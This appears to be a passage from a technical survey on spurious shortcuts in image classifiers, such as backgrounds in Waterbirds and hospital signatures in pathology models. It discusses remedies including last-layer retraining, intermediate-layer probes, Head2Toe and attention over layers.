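The background matches the bird in 95% of the Waterbirds training images but only half of the test images, so a classifier that relied on the background would fail in the same way as the earlier probe for ducks and pheasants. In CelebA, gender is a more one-sided shortcut. About 24% of the women in the training images are blond but only 2% of the men, so being male is strong evidence against "blond", while being female is weak evidence either way.

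Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned one ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and another on CelebA, then measured average accuracy on test images with the same mix of groups as in training. The Waterbirds network averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The CelebA network averaged 94.8%, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The average can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low because rare groups hardly affect it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so a network could misclassify all of them and still average almost 99%.

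Accuracy on the training images did not reveal the problem either. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the images in every group, apparently because they had memorised the exceptions.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure when the worst group is small. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 41% on that group has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy also depends a lot on how the network was trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, though the average was 93.8%. A remedy can therefore look impressive only because it was compared with a weak baseline.

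### Finding a shortcut in the late layers

The last representation is a convenient place to look for shortcuts, because each class score is a weighted sum of its numbers. Multiplying a unit's activation by its weight gives that unit's contribution to the score. For example, a unit with a weight of 0.8 in the score for "waterbird" and an activation of 2 on a picture of a gull at sea contributes 1.6. If the images that activate this unit most strongly all show waves, with or without a bird, part of the score comes from the waves.

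Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to whole layers in *Activation Atlas*. They collected activations from about a million images, arranged them on a map so that similar ones were close together, and synthesised a picture from the average activation in each small region. One can then keep only the regions that most favour a particular class. For "wok", some of these regions showed noodles, which suggested that the network was using noodles as a shortcut for recognising woks. The researchers confirmed this by pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, which changed the network's answer to "wok".

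Another test is to remove the suspected cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the training birds had the matching background. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each version, then tested it on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

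| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Networks trained with a stronger link between bird and background did worse on ordinary test images, but all of them recognised the birds on a grey background about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a confusing background outweighed the evidence from the bird but did not erase it.

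In the last row, the network was trained only on grey backgrounds and could not have learned the shortcut, but its accuracy still fell by 20 points on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds evidently lower accuracy by themselves. An overall drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a network relies on a shortcut than errors concentrated in the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

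Some cues cannot be covered up because they affect the whole image, such as the colour of the dye that a laboratory uses on tissue. In these cases, one can fit a probe to predict a label that should not matter, such as the hospital or the camera. If the probe succeeds, a classifier trained on the same representation could use that information as a shortcut. As with any probed property, a separate test is needed to show whether the classifier does use it.

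### Hospital signatures in medical images

The early examples came from chest X-rays. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Zech and colleagues (2018) found networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens, which differed between hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found shortcuts in networks that diagnosed COVID-19. These networks did well on images from their training sources but much worse on images from other hospitals.

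Much of the recent evidence concerns pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on millions of microscope images of tissue. Other researchers reuse them for tasks such as recognising types of cancer. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and these differences leave identifiable traces in every image.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked for this signature in ten such models. They took 2,000 small image patches, ten from each of ten slides for every available combination of five cancer types and five medical centres. Then they fitted linear classifiers to the frozen representations, one to predict the cancer type and one to predict the centre.

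| Model | Centre | Type of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| SRA | 69.2% | 48.6% |

Always guessing the most common centre or cancer would have scored 25%. The two columns are not quite comparable, because every patch carries the stain but some may show too little to identify the cancer. If patches from the same slide were in both the training and test folds, the scores could also partly reflect features specific to that slide.

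De Jong and colleagues also measured which signal dominates the representation. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations and computed

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. If 30 of a patch's neighbours have the same cancer and 40 come from the same centre, the ratio is 0.75. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had 0.74.

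To connect this with errors, they classified each patch by the labels of its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. They tested only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so by chance about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. But a neighbour-based classifier is especially sensitive to the overall arrangement of the representation, and a linear classifier could give the centre less weight.

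BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a larger study it published in June 2026 with the company Aignostics and others, covering 20 models and about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. Probes identified each patch's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, and all 20 models lacked robustness to some degree. In one case, a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Aignostics has an interest in the result because it sells a model that it promotes as more robust, but the researchers have made the data and code public.

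One such patch does not show how often diagnosis suffers. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this by raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from zero to complete, while keeping the number of slides the same. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were always independent. They used six frozen models and four datasets of whole slides, each with two diagnoses and two hospitals.

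They measured the correlation with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two centres supplied 100 benign and 100 malignant slides between them. *V* is 0 if each centre supplied half of each kind, 0.5 if one centre supplied 75 of the malignant slides and 25 of the benign ones, and 1 if one centre supplied all the malignant slides and none of the benign ones.

Accuracy fell as *V* increased, across models and datasets. This drop is much better evidence of a shortcut than a probe for the hospital, because only the correlation in the training slides had changed. CONCH and KEEP, two models pretrained on images together with text, lost little accuracy on breast cancer slides even at high correlations, while most other combinations of model and dataset deteriorated substantially.

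Carretero and colleagues suggest that pretraining with text may make representations less dependent on the hospital. Their evidence is weak, because the six models differ in many other ways. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) found that representations from PLIP, another model trained on images and text, clustered strongly by centre.

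*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more favourable results from a comparison of seven networks on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. Even the best lost 6% to 10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions, but adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the lost accuracy. In ordinary use, hospital and diagnosis are seldom as closely linked as in Carretero and colleagues' most extreme training sets. The risk is greatest when one hospital supplies most of the cases of a disease and another supplies most of the healthy tissue.

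### Retraining only the last layer

If the representation contains both the bird and the background, changing the classifier's weights may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this deep feature reweighting, and others call it last-layer retraining. It has four steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way, then freeze everything except the final classifier.
2. Take labelled images that were not used for training and sort them into groups. Keep all the images in the smallest group and choose the same number at random from each of the others.
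3. Discard the old classifier and fit a new one to the last representations of these balanced images.
4. Compare the old and new classifiers on test images, separately for each group.

The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced selection has 532, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in the last representation of a ResNet-50. To avoid overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They also repeated the fit on ten random selections and averaged the weights.

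In a simplified example, a representation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. An old classifier with weights 1 and 1.5 gives a waterbird on land a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it answers "landbird". A new classifier trained on balanced images can set the background's weight to zero, because the background no longer predicts the label. The same image then scores 1 and is classified correctly.

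The next table compares this method with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), developed by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training images.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
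|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining the last layer worked about as well as training the whole network with group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training images. Both methods reduced average accuracy by a few points, because the shortcut helps on images with the same mix of groups as the training data.

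### Why success shows that the feature was present

Retraining the last layer repairs the classifier and also tests why it failed. The new classifier can only take weighted sums of numbers that the frozen network already produces. If it recognises waterbirds on land in new images, those numbers must contain enough information about the bird, so the original failure came from the classifier's weights, as in the "weighted wrongly" row of the diagnostic table.

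Success does not show where the feature came from. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have had good bird features before they saw any Waterbirds images. This makes little difference to someone reusing a network. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit, which served as the shortcut, in the top half and an object that is harder to recognize, such as a car or truck, in the bottom half.

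When the digit always matched the label, these networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear classifier could still do well if the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse with cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three cases. A few exceptions in the training data were apparently enough to make the network learn the harder feature.

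It is uncertain why the method works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that worst-group accuracy can improve even when the images used to train the new classifier are as unbalanced as the original training data. The paper's experiments did not support its first explanation, that images held back from training reduce the effects of neural collapse. An improvement therefore shows that the network already contained the useful feature, but not that balancing the groups caused the improvement.

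Higher worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network has stopped relying on a shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to pictures of skin lesions, some of which show a coloured patch on the skin. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. Neither group has a patch, so the patch cannot help to tell them apart, and part of the gain may have come from classifying more lesions as malignant.

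Last-layer retraining also assumes that the rare group will look the same in future. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the images within the rare group of a dataset of coloured digits, and the method then did much worse. The same paper points out that three landbird species in Waterbirds are wrongly labelled as waterbirds, so a difference of a point or two between methods on that dataset means little.

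If retraining the last layer fails, the feature may still be readable elsewhere in the network. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) often got better results from earlier layers.

### Removing the shortcut or changing the images

One can also try to delete the shortcut from the representation rather than give it less weight, for instance by removing the direction found by a probe trained to predict the hospital. Carretero and colleagues tested a related correction, ComBat, which estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the numbers in the representation, then reverses those changes while trying to preserve biological differences.

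The correction lowered the summary score, which averages accuracy over all levels of correlation, in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and classifier. The average change was −0.63 points. The largest gain was 7.84 points, on slides of lymph nodes, and the largest loss was 8.48 points, on slides of breast cancer.

A possible reason is that the correction removes part of the effect of the diagnosis along with the effect of the hospital. Suppose malignancy raises one number in the representation by 1, and hospital B raises it by another 0.5. If 10% of hospital A's slides and 90% of hospital B's are malignant, the hospital averages are 0.1 and 1.4. After subtracting them, a malignant slide from B has the value 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, and a benign slide from A has −0.1. These two most common kinds of slide now differ by only 0.2 on this number, although malignancy raises it by 1. ComBat is more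 sophisticated than subtracting averages, but it can't separate the two effects using the training slides if all the malignant ones come from one hospital and all the benign ones from the other.

BIFOLD's announcement is more positive about corrections of this kind, reporting that several substantially reduced errors due to the hospital, though none eliminated them. The 2026 results therefore do not rule out such corrections, but anyone using one should check the diagnosis itself as well as whether a probe can still identify the hospital.

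The other approach is to change the training images so that the shortcut stops predicting the label, for example by giving objects random backgrounds, and then retrain either the last layer or the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these two kinds of retraining on a well-known weakness of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks usually follow the texture when a picture's shape suggests one object and its texture another. The changed images were copies of ImageNet pictures with their textures replaced by those of paintings. In the table, "shape" is the share of answers that followed the shape, and the last column is accuracy on artificially damaged images.

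| What was trained | Images used | Shape | ImageNet accuracy | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Last layer only | Changed | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Whole network | Changed | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Retraining only the last layer on both kinds of image produced about two thirds of the increase in shape-based answers that retraining the whole network did. On damaged images, it gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for retraining the whole network. The frozen representation evidently contained a good deal of information about shape, but it lacked features that stay reliable when images are damaged. Retraining the whole network on changed images alone produced the largest increase in shape-based answers and the largest drop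 in ordinary accuracy.

Researchers have also begun to apply this approach to pathology models. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small set of additional weights on strongly altered images. The resulting features showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from. As with ComBat, this does not guarantee better diagnoses.

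### Several shortcuts at once

All these remedies require someone to know or suspect what the shortcut is. Last-layer retraining originally needed a group label for every image it used. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* found that it can work surprisingly well without group labels, though choosing between models still required them. Group labels also become harder to collect as shortcuts multiply. Two classes and five shortcuts that can each be present or absent produce 64 groups. If two unrelated shortcuts each match the label in 95% of images, both mislead in only 0.25%, or about 12 images in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

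Correcting one shortcut can increase the harm from another. Li and colleagues (2022) called this a Whac-a-Mole problem. One of their test sets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object near the car.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model. The model gives each cue a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the cue agrees with the label in training. It adds the weights of the cues that point to the correct class and subtracts the weights of the cues that point away from it. The model's answer is correct if the total is positive.

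Suppose the car itself indicates the right class in 90% of training images, which gives it a value of 2.2, and the background and the nearby object each do so in 95%, which gives them each a value of 2.9. For a city car parked in the countryside next to a city object, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2, so the classifier is right. If someone then corrects the reliance on the object, so that its value becomes zero, the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier is wrong because the object no longer offsets the background.

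The total for the worst case, a city car with both a country background and a country object, still rises from −3.6 to −0.7, though this is not yet enough for a correct answer. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting another shortcut never reduces worst-group accuracy, even if it harms particular groups. The classifier is right on every group once the value of the true cue exceeds the combined value of the remaining shortcuts, so correcting all of them is not always necessary.

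These results assume that the cues are independent, given the label, and that every training image has been edited to break the link between the corrected shortcuts and the label. When Alavi edited only half of the images in a simulation, 35% of the predicted declines occurred. Experiments with deep networks matched the theory's pattern of gains and losses, but the simple formula is unlikely to predict the size of these changes for a large pretrained network.

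A program that automatically replaces an image's background may also erase part of the object, making the image's label wrong. Alavi calculates how many such mistakes the linear model can tolerate. If the true cue is right 95% of the time and one uncorrected shortcut is right 90% of the time, the model classifies every group correctly as long as fewer than (0.95 − 0.90)/(2 × 0.95 − 1), or about 5.6%, of the edits are faulty. With no shortcut left, the limit is 50%. In a simulation where the training data had no other errors, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance, so it is sensible to check a sample of the edited images by eye and to stop training before the model classifies every one of them correctly.

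Unknown shortcuts remain the hardest case. Alavi cites a proof that training data alone cannot identify them, because two accounts of how the data arose can fit equally well yet imply that different features will stay reliable. He looks for candidates by having other models describe the images a classifier gets wrong and those it gets right with confidence, then tests whether editing the differences changes the classifier's scores. When he supplied a library of exact edits, the method chose the right ones and did better than methods using group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With automatically generated edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits. The method also depends on the shortcut appearing in an image's description, which is more likely for a forest behind a bird than for a slight difference in how a hospital stains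 its slides.

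## Using earlier layers without retraining the network

If a probe on an earlier layer beats the probe on the last representation, the simplest fix is to use the earlier probe as the classifier. The network stays frozen, and the layers after the chosen one don't need to be computed. Other methods combine features from several layers, which removes the need to pick one but requires fitting more weights.

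### A classifier on one earlier layer

Uselis and Oh call such a probe an intermediate layer classifier. Theirs uses all of a layer's activations, without averaging them over positions. They tested it on nine datasets with pretrained networks. The experiments used four sets of labelled images, and the table shows where each came from.

| Use of the images | Source labels only | With target labels |
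|---|---|---|
| Training the network | Source | Source |
| Fitting the new classifier | Source | Target |
| Choosing the layer and settings | Target | Target |
| Final test | Target | Target |

For Waterbirds, the source images are the ordinary training set, and the target images used to fit a classifier are a balanced selection from the held-out set. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, a face dataset with more than one shortcut. Using target labels to fit a classifier to the last representation is the last-layer retraining described earlier.

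| Dataset | Last representation, source labels | Best earlier layer, source labels | Last representation, target labels | Best earlier layer, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

Moving to an earlier layer, using only source labels, raised worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 26 on CelebA. Correct-N-Contrast, which trains a special network to resist shortcuts, did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 88.5%, and clearly better on CelebA, at 88.8%.

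The results with target labels help explain the original failure. In a separate comparison of layers on Waterbirds, classifiers trained with target labels scored 93.9% on the last representation and 94.0% on the layer before it. With source labels, they scored 79.4% and 86.7%. The last representation held the information, but a classifier fitted to source images used it badly, which is the "weighted wrongly" pattern again. The target-label scores are probably a little high because Uselis and Oh used the test images to choose the settings, but this should affect both layers about equally.

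The two layers are also more alike than their numbering implies, because in Uselis and Oh's division of a ResNet-50, layer 7 is the output of the last block and layer 8 is that output averaged over its positions. A classifier on layer 7 can do everything that one on layer 8 can, and it can also give the centre of the picture more weight than the edges. That may help when the bird is in the middle and the misleading background surrounds it. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence for using an earlier stage of processing. The CelebA result is better evidence, because a classifier on layer 5, two blocks before the last, reached 80.6% with source labels.

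### Why source labels work better on an earlier layer

Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers change less between source and target images. They took the images of one group, such as blond men, and calculated

*s* = |1 − *d*(source, target) / *d*(source, source)|,

where *d* is the average squared distance between the representations of two images. If source images are 10 apart on average, and a source image and a target image are 15 apart, *s* is |1 − 15/10| = 0.5. A value of 0 means that target images are as far from the source images as the source images are from each other.

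On CelebA and MultiCelebA, *s* for the rare groups was highest at the last representation and much lower in earlier layers. Both sets of images show the same kind of person, so an unfamiliar group can't explain the difference. Memorisation is a plausible explanation. If the network memorised the exceptions to the shortcut, it may have moved those images to the right side of the boundary but not new ones. Fitting a new classifier to the same images would then do little to reduce reliance on the shortcut. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

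Earlier layers may also score higher because their representations are larger. In a ResNet-18 for small pictures, layer 6 has 4,096 numbers and the last representation has 512. Uselis and Oh reduced every layer to 512 numbers by keeping the directions along which the activations vary most. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage, this lowered layer 6's score from 75.3% to 74.6%, still above the last representation's 69.9%, so size explained little of its lead. Size explained more of layer 5's lead, which fell from 4.4 points to 1.5.

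Adding a hidden layer of 512 units to the classifier on the last representation raised its accuracy on the damaged images only from 70.3% to 71.0%, while a linear classifier two layers earlier scored 75.7%. These classifiers were fitted with target labels, so the last representation seems to have lost useful information here, or at least made it hard to recover. Using an earlier layer can therefore help for two different reasons, and comparing classifiers fitted with source labels and with target labels helps to distinguish them.

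### The cost of choosing a layer

Uselis and Oh chose the layer using labelled target images, so "source labels only" is a slightly misleading description. Someone with such labels could use them to retrain the last layer, which gave 92.9% on Waterbirds, almost six points more than the best earlier layer with source labels. Choosing a layer may need fewer labels than fitting a classifier, but Uselis and Oh used the whole held-out set to choose the layer for their main results on shortcuts.

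The same problem affects the experiments with small amounts of target data. When at most 3% of the target images were available for fitting, earlier layers beat the last by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. But the remaining 97% served as validation images. Someone who had only the 3% would have to use part of it to choose the layer, and might choose badly.

One way to avoid this is to choose in advance which activations to use. For the ResNets that Uselis and Oh tested, layer 7 beat layer 8 on every dataset, so the output of the last block before averaging is a reasonable default. In a transformer, the feed-forward activation of the last layer is a comparable default, though it does not suit every network.

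Vision transformers also gained less from earlier layers. The table shows the gain over the last representation when the classifiers had plenty of target labels.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 16.8 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 with artificial damage | 1.6 points | −0.2 points |

In the first dataset, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit itself does, but it is useless in the test. All these gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose the layers using the test images. With only source labels, the transformer gained about 1 point on the damaged CIFAR-100 images. On four sets of unusual ImageNet pictures, the average gains over several networks were between 0.3 and 2 points, but the researchers again chose the layer using the test images.

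Moving the classifier to an earlier layer can also lower accuracy on images that resemble the source data. In Uselis and Oh's experiments, accuracy on such images generally rose with depth and was at or near its highest at the last representation. A shop whose customers send both catalogue-style and phone pictures should therefore test the new classifier on both.

### Selecting features from every layer

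A task may need features from several layers, such as the texture of a leaf and the shape of the whole plant. Joining the activations from all layers into one list would include both, but a classifier trained on such a long list would easily overfit. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) instead selects a small share of the features for each task.

Their argument for using all layers starts from the observation that fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. For small changes, the output of the fine-tuned network is approximately

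*F*(*x*; *w*\*) ≈ *F*(*x*; *w*) + Σᵢ *cᵢ*(*x*)*hᵢ*,

where *w* and *w*\* are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and the sum runs over the activations *hᵢ* in every layer. The reason is that changing a weight by a small amount changes the input of the next unit by that amount multiplied by *hᵢ*. The coefficient *cᵢ*(*x*) combines the changes to all the weights that *hᵢ* passes through with their effects on the output. If these coefficients are similar for all images, a linear classifier on all the activations can do roughly what fine-tuning does. But they may differ a good deal between images, and fine-tuning may change the weights by more than a small amount, so the argument does not guarantee similar accuracy.

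The method has five steps:

1. Run the target images through the frozen network and record activations throughout it, at 52 places in a ResNet-50. Average neighbouring positions to shorten the lists.
2. Scale the features from each layer so that they have a total length of 1, then join them into one list.
3. Fit a linear classifier to this list with the penalty λ Σᵢ √(Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ*²), where *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of feature *i* in the score for class *j*.
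4. Give each feature the score *sᵢ* = √(Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ*²) and keep the features with the highest scores. Cross-validation on the training images decides how many to keep.
5. Fit a new linear classifier to the selected features, without a penalty.

The penalty treats all the weights of one feature as a group. A feature with weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0 for three classes has a score of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, while one with weights 0.1, 0 and 0 has a score of 0.1. The penalty tends to push whole groups towards zero, which lets the program drop a feature for every class at once. Without the scaling in step 2, features with small activations would get high scores just because they need larger weights.

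Evci and colleagues tested the method on the 19 tasks of VTAB-1k, a benchmark with 1,000 training images per task. The tasks fall into three groups. The first uses ordinary photographs, the second uses images from special equipment such as satellites and microscopes, and the third involves tasks such as counting objects or judging distance, mostly in computer-generated scenes. The table shows each group's average accuracy, calculated from the published results for the 19 tasks.

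| Network and tasks | Linear classifier on last representation | Head2Toe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 65.2% | 70.5% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-50, special equipment | 80.6% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| ResNet-50, counting and distance | 38.1% | 53.7% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, all 19 tasks | 57.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| Transformer, photographs | 59.7% | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| Transformer, special equipment | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.7% |
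| Transformer, counting and distance | 34.2% | 46.6% | 52.2% |
| Transformer, all 19 tasks | 52.8% | 63.3% | 63.2% |

Head2Toe matched fine-tuning on average, with about 0.6% as much computing and 1% as much storage for each task. The comparison somewhat favours Head2Toe, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for it and only four for fine-tuning. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet and the results are four years old, so the accuracies themselves are a poor guide to current networks.

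The group averages do not clearly support Evci and colleagues' conclusion that Head2Toe was better than fine-tuning on tasks far from the source data. Head2Toe's largest lead was on ordinary photographs, where fine-tuning with 1,000 images probably overfitted, and fine-tuning did better on the counting and distance group. With the ResNet-50, fine-tuning's lead on that group comes from a single task, and without that task Head2Toe leads by about two points. With the transformer, fine-tuning stays ahead.

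There is stronger evidence that distant tasks benefit more from earlier layers. Evci and colleagues measured how close a task was to the source data as the accuracy of a linear classifier on the last representation minus the accuracy of a network trained from scratch. When they added one earlier layer to the last representation, the improvement was larger for more distant tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between closeness and improvement. However, a low score for the linear classifier both makes a task look distant and leaves more room to improve. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how they defined the two quantities, which makes the evidence weaker than it first appears.

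They also checked whether the extra features helped only by making the feature list longer. Adding the best earlier layer improved accuracy by 3.5% on average. Adding the last representation of a second network, which gave a list of the same length, fell about 1% short of that. Most of the gain could therefore have come from adding any set of good features, but using the earlier layer did not require a second network.

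### Learning weights over layers

Head2Toe makes one selection for a whole task. The method of Ciernik and colleagues uses attention, so the weight on each layer can also vary from image to image. Each layer supplies two summaries, its class token and the average of its patches, so a 12-layer network gives 24. The method weights these summaries much as an attentive probe weights patches, but it first applies two learned linear transformations to each summary, one to determine its weight and the other to produce what goes into the weighted sum. It does this several times in parallel with different transformations, joins the results, and passes them to a linear classifier.

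Ciernik and colleagues tested nine networks from three families (CLIP, DINOv2 and transformers trained with labels) on 20 datasets. They chose the settings using part of the training images, so the test images did not influence the choice. The next table compares their method with attention over all the patches of the last layer and attention over that layer's two summaries. It shows the average gain of each, in percentage points, over a linear probe on the last layer's class token.

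| Dataset | Linear probe | Last layer, all patches | Last layer, two summaries | All layers, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.1% | 30.3 | 7.4 | 27.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 71.5% | 18.0 | 4.7 | 13.5 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 59.1% | 7.7 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (retinas) | 45.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Country-211 (countries) | 21.5% | −0.8 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
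| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.9% | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| PCAM (tissue) | 82.0% | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Pets | 94.0% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 75.7% | 5.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Using summaries from all layers instead of only the last added 3.7 points on average. Attention over the last layer's patches added almost as much overall, and it added more on house numbers and traffic signs. So for those two tasks, the last layer still contained much of the necessary information, but the class token had lost it. On retinas and facial expressions, the earlier layers seem to have supplied information that attention over the last layer's patches did not recover.

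Ciernik and colleagues also combined the two approaches, using attention over all the patches from four layers. On the four datasets they tested, this did better than either approach alone. The improvement was largest where small details mattered, as with traffic signs.

The learned weights show which layers a task uses. For pets and CIFAR pictures, which resemble the pretraining images, most of the weight went to the last layers. For satellite images and facial expressions, more went to middle layers, especially their averaged patches. The pattern depended more on the dataset than on the size of the network. A large weight does not prove that a layer is necessary, since another layer may contain the same information. In separate probes, though, accuracy on satellite images and traffic signs also peaked in the middle of the network, between layers 6 and 8 of 12.

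For ten classes and a transformer with 768 numbers per token, attention over layers has about 4.7 million weights, compared with 7,690 for a linear probe on one token. On tissue images, it fitted the training images much better than the linear probe did. On the test images, it gained less than a plain linear classifier on all the layers, which gained 5.3 points. That dataset has 262,144 training images, so a large training set does not always prevent overfitting. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that the long training contributed, along with averaging, which dilutes signs of disease in small regions.

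### Training a network to bring its middle features to the output

A developer can also solve the problem before anyone else reuses the network. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 50-layer transformer with 1.9 billion weights to match images with their captions, using 5.4 billion pairs. They then trained it further on 22 million videos. Its ordinary output was very good at recognising objects, averaging 86.6% on six ImageNet-style tests without any training on the target labels. For other tasks, the best features were in middle layers, and the best layer depended on the task.

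The main evidence is that some middle layers, kept frozen, rivalled AIMv2 on language tasks, such as answering questions about pictures, and DINOv2 on spatial tasks, such as judging depth. The versions of AIMv2 and DINOv2 used in the comparison were among the strongest networks for those tasks. The spatial result matters because training a network to match whole images with captions does not directly reward it for recording where things are.

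To make these features available at the output, Bolya and colleagues trained two more versions of the network. They adapted one to a large language model. They trained the other, the spatial version, to reproduce the network's own frozen features at its output, and used SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, to teach it which patches belong together. The spatial version helped set a then-record score of 66.0 for detecting objects in COCO.

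The extra training could have improved the features as well as moved them, and SAM 2 contributed knowledge from outside the network. That record is therefore weaker evidence than the frozen comparison that the features were already in the middle layers. The developer has already done this training, so someone with a new task can try the spatial version like any other frozen network, with a probe on its last layer.

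### Choosing between these repairs

The table compares the options for someone with a new task. The storage figures for one layer and for attention over layers assume ten classes and 768 numbers per token.

| Option | Target labels | Computing | Storage for each task | Risk of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier layer | A few to choose the layer, more to fit the classifier | One pass per image, which can stop early | 7,690 weights after averaging | Low after averaging, higher with every position |
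| Head2Toe | Tested with 1,000 | One pass, then a fit to as many as 1.7 million features | About 1% of the network | High before selection |
| Attention over layers | Tested with 1,020 or more | One pass, then repeated fits to find good settings | 4.7 million weights | Moderate, and serious on some datasets |
| Perception Encoder's further training | None for the further training, then as for a probe | Large, but the developer does it once | A new network, then a small classifier for each task | As for a probe |

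With a few dozen labels, it is best to choose one layer in advance and fit a small, strongly regularised classifier there. About a thousand labels are enough to compare layers or select features, as long as some images remain for testing. Attention over layers makes most sense when probes on different layers succeed on different images. If an attentive probe on the last layer does just as well, it is the simpler choice because it doesn't require storing activations from the other layers.

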